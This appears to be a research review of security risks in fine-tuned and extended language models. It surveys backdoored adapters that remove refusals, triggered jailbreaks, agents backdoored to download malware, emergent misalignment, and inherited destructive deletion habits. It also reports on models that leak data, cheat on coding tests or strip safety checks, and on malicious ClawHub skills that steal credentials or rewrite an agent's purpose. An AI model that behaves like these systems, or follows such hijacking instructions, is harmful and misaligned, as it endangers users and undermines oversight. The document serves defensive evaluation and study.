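In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the feed-forward merge on two small chat models, using a backdoor meant to stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They measured refusals on 99 jailbreak prompts.

Qwen3-4B refused 98% to 99% of the prompts before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions fell by only about one percentage point. The merge involved no further training, but Li and colleagues had first trained the backdoor adapter on the same commonsense dataset as the task adapter, which may have helped preserve accuracy.

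Llama 3.2 3B refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge and 4% to 5% after it. Li and colleagues count every prompt the model doesn't refuse as a successful attack, so the attack scored 95% to 96% on Llama, higher than on Qwen, even though it didn't reduce refusals. They attribute Llama's low initial refusal rate to weak safety training. But the same model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in two of their other tests, so the prompts or the setup may be a better explanation.

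In the Qwen experiment, Li and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The result therefore shows that the model stopped declining, but not how harmful or competent its answers were.

### Is lost refusal a changed disposition?

Qwen stopped refusing harmful requests, though nothing in its context instructed it to. Those requests were also unrelated to the question answering that the task adapter was for. Together, these facts are enough to count this as a changed disposition rather than an instructed act. The behavior would also return in every session but, as with identity files, that is only weak evidence of a changed disposition.

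A behavior that appears only on a trigger can still be part of a model's disposition, even if the model behaves differently the rest of the time. Dispositions are usually conditional, just as a short-tempered person is calm until provoked. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of behavior the trigger affects. In Lelle's classifier, the trigger flips one label, which is hardly a disposition in any interesting sense. In Qwen, it affected almost the whole range of requests that the model used to decline.

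The retest doesn't show that Qwen's loss of refusal depended on the trigger, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the merged model refused without it. The merged model may have become more compliant in general, since training can weaken refusals without any trigger. In another of their experiments, further training on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs cut Qwen3-4B's refusals from 100% to 22%.

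Li and colleagues did compare behavior with and without the trigger for a different backdoor, which they trained into the models directly. The chat version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 56% and zero. A safety test without the trigger would have missed the harmful behavior in both models. For Llama 3.2 1B, which had no safety training, the figures were 84% and 78%, so the trigger made little difference.

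They then trained the models on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. Qwen's compliance with the trigger fell from 56% to 6%, but Llama's rose from 82% to 88%. Llama's rise is only three of the 50 test prompts, so the training probably had no effect on Llama. An operator can't assume that a little extra safety training will remove this kind of backdoor.

A model that loses the habit of refusing does more of what other people ask, but it doesn't gain a goal. A backdoor that makes a model favor a particular product comes closer to giving it one.

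### Backdoors in adapters that people already use

In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors, some of which make an adapter misbehave on a trigger. They started from existing public adapters, without access to the original training data, and blended each one with a poisoned copy. The table shows how often the unwanted behavior appeared with and without the trigger.

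| Adapter's job | Unwanted behavior | Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Calls harmful content safe | Fixed sentence | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| Masking personal data | Leaks the data | Fixed sentence | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| General chat | Gives negative, biased descriptions | Topic | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Medical advice | Recommends a certain brand of medicine | Topic | 67.1% | 33.8% |

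The adapters did their advertised jobs about as well as before, with no score falling by more than 1.4 points. But the backdoors were poorly hidden, especially in the chat and medical adapters, which misbehaved about a third of the time without the trigger. A topic may be a less precise trigger than a fixed sentence because it has no clear boundary, but the tasks also differed, which could have affected the results.

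This leakage makes a backdoor easier to discover, but it also affects more users. A medical adapter that recommends one brand in a third of its ordinary answers has something close to a general preference for that brand. Chen and colleagues could reduce the leakage, but the trigger then usually worked less often. *JailbreakLoRA* describes a related difficulty: the attack and the useful task tend to interfere with each other during training because they have so little in common. This and the results above suggest that hiding a backdoor in a capable adapter takes more skill than Lelle's classifier would imply.

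### Adapters offered as reasoning upgrades

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, got a much sharper difference between behavior with and without the trigger. In their scenario, the publisher advertises an adapter as an upgrade to a model's reasoning. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on a standard set of harmful requests. The adapted models complied 99% to 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% to 3% of the time without it.

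The original models complied with 1% to 22% of the same requests, and adding the adapter made each model safer when the trigger was absent. A user who ran an ordinary safety test before and after installing the adapter would therefore have seen an improvement.

The evidence that the adapters delivered the promised improvement was weaker. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-7B's score on grade-school math rose from 39% to 51%, but the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B fell by two or three points. Larger gains, such as DeepSeek's rise to 81%, appeared only when the adapted models had five attempts. Chang and colleagues think any real gains came from the ordinary reasoning examples in the training data.

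The trigger also changed the reasoning that the models displayed before answering. That reasoning followed the attacker's pattern in 98% to 100% of cases. Some users treat visible reasoning as a sign that an answer is sound, but here the adapter's publisher had shaped the reasoning as well as the answer.

Further training on safety-conscious reasoning reduced compliance with the trigger to 1% for Qwen and zero for Llama. It also raised outright refusals of harmless requests from 16% to 30% for Qwen and from 14% to 22% for Llama. This training worked better than the 50 refusal examples did on Li and colleagues' Llama model, but the backdoors and training methods were different.

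### Backdoored agents

All of these models produced labels or text, and there is less evidence on agents that use tools. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TrojanPlugin, whose adapters made a model misuse its tools, for example by adding a malicious download. Another attack, BadAgent, used LoRA-type methods to put backdoors into agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues retested BadAgent on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The agents carried out instructions on a computer's operating system, and the trigger was supposed to make them download malware. LoRA adapters failed to implant the backdoor in these smaller models, so Li and colleagues retrained all the weights instead. The table shows how often the agents tried to download the malware, depending on how much of the training data was poisoned.

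| Model | 50% poisoned: with trigger | 50% poisoned: without | 17% poisoned: with trigger | 17% poisoned: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat version | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat version | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

Only the smallest model learned a reliable backdoor that stayed mostly hidden. The attack on the larger models was mostly unreliable when less than half the data was poisoned. With half poisoned, these models usually tried to download the malware whether or not the trigger was present. This habit is a changed disposition, but a very narrow one, well short of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to many kinds of harmful behavior.

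The test was small and simple. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per condition, and Li and colleagues searched a single response for signs of the malware instead of letting the agent work through a whole task. Retraining all the weights also produces a new model, which is much more to ask a user to install than an adapter. So it is unclear how well a LoRA adapter could plant a hidden behavior in a current agent that works over many steps.

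In the retest, every model scored 100% for following the user's instructions on tasks without the trigger, including the two that also tried to download malware every time. An operator who checked only whether the agent did what the user asked would have passed them all.

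## Experiments with adapters that change behavior broadly

The backdoored adapters mostly changed one kind of behavior. The most direct evidence of a broader change in disposition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes without anyone intending it.

### From insecure code to unrelated questions

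Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws, with no warning to the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes recommended crimes or praised dictators in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum set to exclude nonsense.

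*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had picked up the malicious intent that unrequested insecure code implies.

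The second control has held up less well. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code with and without the educational framing, misaligned answers were, if anything, more common with it (4.5% to 8.0%) than without it (1.8% to 5.2%).

### How small the adapter can be

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. They trained LoRA adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They tried models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and adapters as small as a rank-1 update to one matrix. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and Soligo's 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of answers stayed coherent.

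A rank-1 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has only 8,192 parameters and can shift the matrix's output along one direction. It can hold very little new knowledge, so it probably works by strengthening something the model already contains.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the subject of the bad examples hardly matters. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. All the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training doesn't fully explain it.

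### A bad character the model already knows

Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Adopting a malicious character makes every example of bad advice more likely at once, so it is an efficient way to fit the training data. But the character's other behavior then also shows up in unrelated conversations.

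To test this, they compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, each with its own direction. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled the misalignment normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the bad behavior.

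Similar results hold in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering single features in four open-weight models, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Steering was less effective at reversing misalignment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%, and steering it toward honesty reduced the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

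Nadaf ran a stricter test by finding the directions before any bad training took place. Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once under a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of persona directions. Nadaf then did two things with them:

- Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.
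- Adding the directions to the untouched model produced misalignment that grew with the dose, up to 45.4%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The first result is more informative, since getting reckless answers by adding a "reckless speaker" direction is not very surprising. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may simply have prevented it from portraying a bad character at all. When a model was already misaligned, removing the directions while it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf's edits to the finished weights also failed, so the persona explanation doesn't yet give an operator a way to clean a downloaded adapter.

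### A less mysterious explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that talk of evil personas obscures this. On their account, the effects of bad training spread most to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data.

They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the base model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness". In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to closer prompts scored as more evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). Closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended for the three advice datasets, which could explain part of the result, but not for the insecure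 code dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Shared persona | Similarity to training data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts draw bad answers? | Any that give a bad character an opening | Mostly those close to the training data | Closer prompts drew worse answers in all 12 settings |
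| Do different datasets shift the same direction? | Yes | Only if the datasets are alike | Advice datasets do, but code and advice don't |
| Does it resemble prompting a model to be evil? | Yes | No | It depends on the model |

The second row is the strongest evidence against a single universal persona. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut misalignment by about half on average.

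The evidence for the third row is weaker. On average, an evil system prompt produced no consistent link between distance and evilness, but the results varied widely between models. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after bad training, and +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B.

The accounts are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features and lead to different kinds of bad behavior. A model could have several bad characters, each tied to certain kinds of conversation, and training could strengthen the one closest to the training data. The similarity account is more immediately useful to someone testing an adapter, because it suggests where to look for bad behavior.

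### Which models and tasks are most affected

The eight original questions are still the usual test, and they can miss a lot. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained rank-32 adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test items from the same field as the training data. If a model shows a behavior at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift is

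Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. For example, a model that goes from 60% to 80% has a shift of 0.5, because it has used up half the remaining room.

Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size didn't predict the shift. Llama 3.3 70B came second at 0.306, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 0.217. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers had shifts near zero, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test prompts explain the results.

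The largest and smallest shifts may partly have other causes. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its shift may reflect reduced capability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design that let the adapter reach the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers, so its small shift may reflect the adapter's limited reach rather than resistance to the harmful training. Still, the two newest models were the least affected, with Gemma 4 31B at 0.079. Even Gemma 4 had a shift of 0.425 on deception, though deception was already common in all the models before training.

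The insecure-code adapters scored an average of 0.00 across the models on the eight original questions, but had a shift of 0.18 on discrimination. An operator who used only those eight questions would have approved the adapters.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters on bad answers from one of three fields (medicine, finance or sports) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one field to another, but less easily from one task to another. A model with an adapter trained on bad medical tutoring is therefore more likely to give bad sports tutoring than bad medical summaries. Testers tend to vary the topic of their questions, but these results suggest varying the type of request too.

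### Repairs that work only in some contexts

Further training can seem to fix emergent misalignment easily. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples of nearly any task restored alignment.

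*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that very fast recovery from misalignment in its own experiments was largely an artifact of differences in response length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were equalized, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behavior.

The second reason is that a repair may hide the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common repairs. The repaired models looked fine on the standard questions, but the bad behavior returned when the same questions were put in a format resembling the bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

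Researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with only 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt required answers formatted as Python strings. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

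Later training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples mostly removed GPT-4o's misalignment, leaving it close to zero on the standard questions and at 0.41% with the coding prompt.

In **inoculation prompting**, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that training is less likely to change the model's character. This reduced misalignment under ordinary conditions, but GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code in this way misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, including one telling them to be honest. In another experiment, training on the model's own responses limited the misalignment to the exact instruction used in training, where 11.6% of answers were misaligned.

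In a retest of the original educational control, GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o barely changed.

In effect, these models have unintended backdoors. The trigger is an ordinary feature of the training data, such as code formatting, which may appear constantly in a deployed agent's input. Good results on general chat questions are therefore weak evidence that a coding adapter is safe. Asking the same questions in a coding format would be a better test.

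### Harmless data that weakens refusals

An adapter can make an agent less safe even when its training data is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmful tasks.

| Model | Agent | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
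| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

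As with harmless skills, some of the rise in completed harmful tasks comes from greater ability. The web agents could do hardly any ordinary tasks before training, so they would also have failed at many harmful ones. In coding, refusals also fell for all five models, which greater ability can't explain. On the web, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training, so only Llama clearly became less cautious there.

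The likely cause is that the demonstrations contain only tasks an agent should carry out, so the model learns to begin every response by acting. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Opening phrases found by an automatic search restored most of the refusals and reduced success on ordinary tasks much less.

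This is a changed disposition, like the loss of refusals in the backdoored Qwen model. Neither is emergent misalignment, because the agent doesn't start proposing harm on its own. These models are old and mostly small, and they refused few harmful tasks to begin with.

### Traits that survive data filtering

An adapter trained on data generated by another model may pick up unwanted behavior even if its publisher removes every bad example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A "teacher" model prompted to be obsessed with cats generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference, though the data never mentioned cats. The paper's title attributes this effect to LoRA. If that is correct, it would make the effect more relevant to adapters.

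Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment can spread in the same way. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher until 83.3% of its answers were misaligned, then had it respond to harmless prompts and filtered out bad responses. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the student was trained on the teacher's solutions to math problems, the rate was 25.6%. Misalignment also spread when the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only scored them, so inspecting the text would have revealed nothing about the source.

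In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this with agents. They gave a Llama 3.1 8B teacher model a habit of deleting things, then collected records of its work on tasks that didn't require deletion. They discarded any record containing words such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", and used LoRA to train student models on the rest.

The students then faced 100 ambiguous situations, such as finding a suspicious file, in which they could delete, archive or flag something. Their first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When they could investigate and act over up to eight turns, 33.9% of episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, up from 6.4%.

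The size of the effect is uncertain, since three students trained in the same way ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% on the ambiguous tasks. Part of the single-step result also came from this type of training in general, because students of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions became more destructive too. That general effect vanished when students could investigate before acting, but the inherited habit remained. In a more realistic test with a real command line, students inherited a habit of choosing overly permissive file settings, which appeared in 7.7% of cases, up from zero.

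### Does the change carry over to an agent's work?

The deletion habit is broad in that it appeared across accounts, files, databases and cloud systems, but it is the same habit the teacher had. Evidence of a changed disposition would be stronger if training on one kind of misconduct led the agent to commit another kind while using tools.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. The adapted model then acted as an agent in a scenario where it could leak confidential information, which the harmful steps hadn't directly taught it to do.

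| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference. Dixit concludes that the bad disposition was spread throughout the records, but deleting steps also leaves gaps, and nobody has identified which features of the records mattered. The leak test used a single prompt, so the precise rates may not mean much. The change was also limited, with blackmail staying below 3% and no scheming in any of the separate scheming tests.

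Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o after training it on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. The model gave no misaligned answers to their main misalignment questions, yet it became more likely to pretend to have used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. This may be the most realistic risk for a coding adapter, because records of agents' work can easily include unnoticed cheating.

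Adapters can change how an agent uses its tools, including in ways that were absent from the training data. The evidence that adapters can give an agent a goal is much weaker. A chat answer about wanting to rule the world may only be something the character would say, and none of these experiments followed an agent pursuing such a goal over many steps.

Researchers have already released some adapters with this effect. Nadaf used three that Turner and colleagues had published for Qwen2.5-14B, and Li, Dai and colleagues have also released their models. People can therefore download an emergently misaligned adapter as they would any other. These adapters were built to be misaligned, though, so they can't show how often ordinary adapters are. Domingues and colleagues measured near-zero shifts after training on good answers, which suggests that emergent misalignment is uncommon when the data is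 sound. Weaker refusals are probably a more common problem, since harmless demonstrations can be enough to cause them.

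## What surveys of public registries and known incidents show

Researchers built most of the components in these experiments to find out what was possible. Several teams have also searched public registries for skills that attackers published. Nearly all the malicious skills they found steal credentials or install malware. A handful were designed to change the agent's purpose, but none of the reports describes an agent adopting the new one.

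### Three large surveys

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) reported on 98,380 skills from two community registries. The researchers used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these down to 4,287 suspects, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait. Of the suspects, 762 behaved suspiciously. After reviewing those by hand, the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills.

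A March survey in *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 150,108 skills from seven registries. Its software traced how sensitive operations, such as reading a password file and sending data to a server, connect across a skill's text, settings and code. It flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them.

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (June 2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious, while another 121 remained in dispute. Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 hid their purpose behind an ordinary-looking function and the other 49 stated it more or less openly.

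These counts don't form a trend. They depend heavily on method and timing, as searches of ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, show. Two security companies, Koi (2026) and Snyk (2026), searched it in early February, before the March and June surveys.

| Search | ClawHub skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
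| Wang and colleagues | 37,858 | 230 | 0.6% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 30,228 | 48 | 0.2% |

Some of the decline is probably real, because ClawHub grew quickly, removed known malware and began screening new skills. But the results of the first two searches differ by a factor of six, even though the searches took place within days of each other. Koi counted every copy in a large campaign of nearly identical skills, while Snyk counted only the cases its staff had confirmed by hand, and they hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to flag only the clearest cases. The February survey didn't include ClawHub, so it missed the largest known campaign.

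People also misreport survey figures when they repeat them. The headline of Snyk's summary gives 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads, but that is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords. Wang and colleagues then repeated the error.

### What the attackers wanted

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorted 703 malicious ClawHub skills by purpose. Of these, 609 (86.6%) delivered malware, almost always through a fake prerequisite. The skill's instructions list a helper program as required, and the user or the agent installs it. About a third of the 703 skills targeted cryptocurrency. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 (81%).

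The sample is skewed toward known campaigns because Guo and colleagues started from skills named in public security reports, then looked for others by the same accounts or on similar topics. This method could easily have missed a new kind of attack by an unknown publisher.

Twelve of the skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instruction priority. Five redirected the agent's task, three overrode its instructions, two replaced its identity, one contained an instruction to ignore safety rules, and one slanted its output.

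The most extreme examples were two skills from a single publisher. Their text described the skill as a sovereign digital agent that grows and evolves. A helper script searched the agent's prompt for the sentence stating its purpose and replaced it with one telling the agent to serve a named master and advance that master's project. The script also added instructions to collect other agents' system prompts and spread the project to those agents.

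If this worked, it would change the agent's disposition broadly, because the new purpose would apply to every task. But Guo and colleagues confirmed these skills by reading them, and they don't report what an agent did after installing one. Snyk's researchers listed both skills as still available on February 5. Their *Technical Report* says the skills took no malicious action as such, though they inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and were written to persuade it to abandon its safety rules.

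The experiments with identity files give some reason to take the attempt seriously, although the hostile edits that models accepted in them were much more modest. I expect a current model to be more suspicious of an order to serve a stranger, but nobody seems to have tested one with these skills.

Another skill was built to keep working after the user stopped using it. Its setup script added a hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically when a session starts. Every later session fetched and ran code from the attacker's server. Guo and colleagues reasonably group this with attacks on the agent's control system, but it is a code compromise. The software runs the hook without any input from the model, so the model's goals could stay the same.

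### "Agent hijackers" in the February survey

Liu and colleagues appear to have found a much larger share of attacks on the agent itself. They classified 110 of their 157 malicious skills as "data thieves" and 16 (10.2%) as "agent hijackers". Another eight combined both.

The labels "data thief" and "hijacker" describe methods more than aims. A data thief downloads and runs an outside script but doesn't try to override the agent's instructions, and a hijacker does the reverse. Liu and colleagues conclude that hijackers want control rather than data. But one of their main examples is an email skill that told the agent to send a hidden copy of messages to the attacker and not to mention it to the user. That attacker presumably wanted the messages and used instructions to the agent to get them.

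Other hijackers came closer to changing how the agent behaves in general. One was disguised as a tool for making AI more truthful and described as mandatory and impossible to bypass. Another banned the agent from using the tool that lets it ask the user questions. This ban could affect any task in the session, although Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

The 10.2% figure also depends heavily on one publisher, who made 85 of the 157 skills from a template that impersonated different brands. Without those skills, hijackers would make up about a fifth of the total. The number of copies one attacker chose to publish is weak evidence of how common hijacking is.

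The later surveys used yet other categories. Wang and colleagues labeled 26 of their 400 confirmed skills (6.5%) as instruction override or deception, and 359 as data theft. Etteib and colleagues found 82 hidden malicious skills, of which 35 stole credentials, 34 installed malware, 4 disabled safety controls, 4 spied on conversations, 3 connected the agent to an outside controller, and 2 used prompt injection to plant other skills.

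Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its 76 confirmed malicious skills, which seems to contradict these findings mostly because the studies define prompt injection differently. Snyk's scanner classifies a disguised installation command in a skill's text as prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues count a fake prerequisite as malware delivery. The same problem affects how to interpret Liu and colleagues' finding that 84.2% of the malicious elements were in SKILL.md files rather than in code, since text files can also contain commands that download malware.

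### The ClawHub campaign

OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, described an early cluster of malicious ClawHub skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, shared a control server and needed no technical exploit. Koi then audited the whole marketplace and traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers disguised their skills as popular kinds of tools, including 111 as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 28 as automatic updaters. Another 29 skills had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. According to Snyk, publishing a skill required only a Markdown file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

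Each skill came with professional-looking documentation and a fake prerequisite. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't easily scan. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, which usually installed Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and documents. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, adds that the attackers focused on people who leave OpenClaw running all the time, often on a dedicated machine.

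The model may have played no part in the attack if a person pasted the command, but if the agent followed the instruction, doing so led to the code compromise, and a better model might have prevented it. Trend Micro tried one of these skills with two models. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the malware silently or prompted the user. Both models are old now, but the test shows that the same skill can be harmless or harmful depending on the model.

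A few skills outside the campaign contained malicious code themselves and did not rely on a deceptive prerequisite. Two prediction-market tools had a backdoor in the middle of working code, and an ordinary search opened it. A weather tool sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill on ClawHub. A language model also reviews each package. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones, and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain language could still get through.

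By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The new malicious skills included fake security scanners.

### Skills that got past the screening

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after screening had begun. It found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

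Three of the skills were familiar. Two, published on May 17 for stock traders, reused the original campaign's fake-prerequisite trick with a new server and new data-stealing malware. The third hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The other two skills worked without malware, and they are more relevant to an agent's goals. One offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a skill that a user had checked at installation could later promote different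 products.

This is the closest real case to the experiments with advertising in tool descriptions. The agent still appears to advise the user, but the publisher chooses what it recommends and earns a commission. I'd call it an instructed act, because the instructions openly cover financial advice and there is no evidence that the bias spread to anything else. A user could still find it hard to notice, because the result looks like an ordinary recommendation.

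The last skill instructed agents to join a cryptocurrency scheme by pooling money in the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price, give the agents their share and launch it publicly, so that outside buyers might mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Here too the agents act on instructions, but many of them work together for someone other than their owners. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost.

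OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help to screen skills.

### Incidents with MCP servers and coding agents

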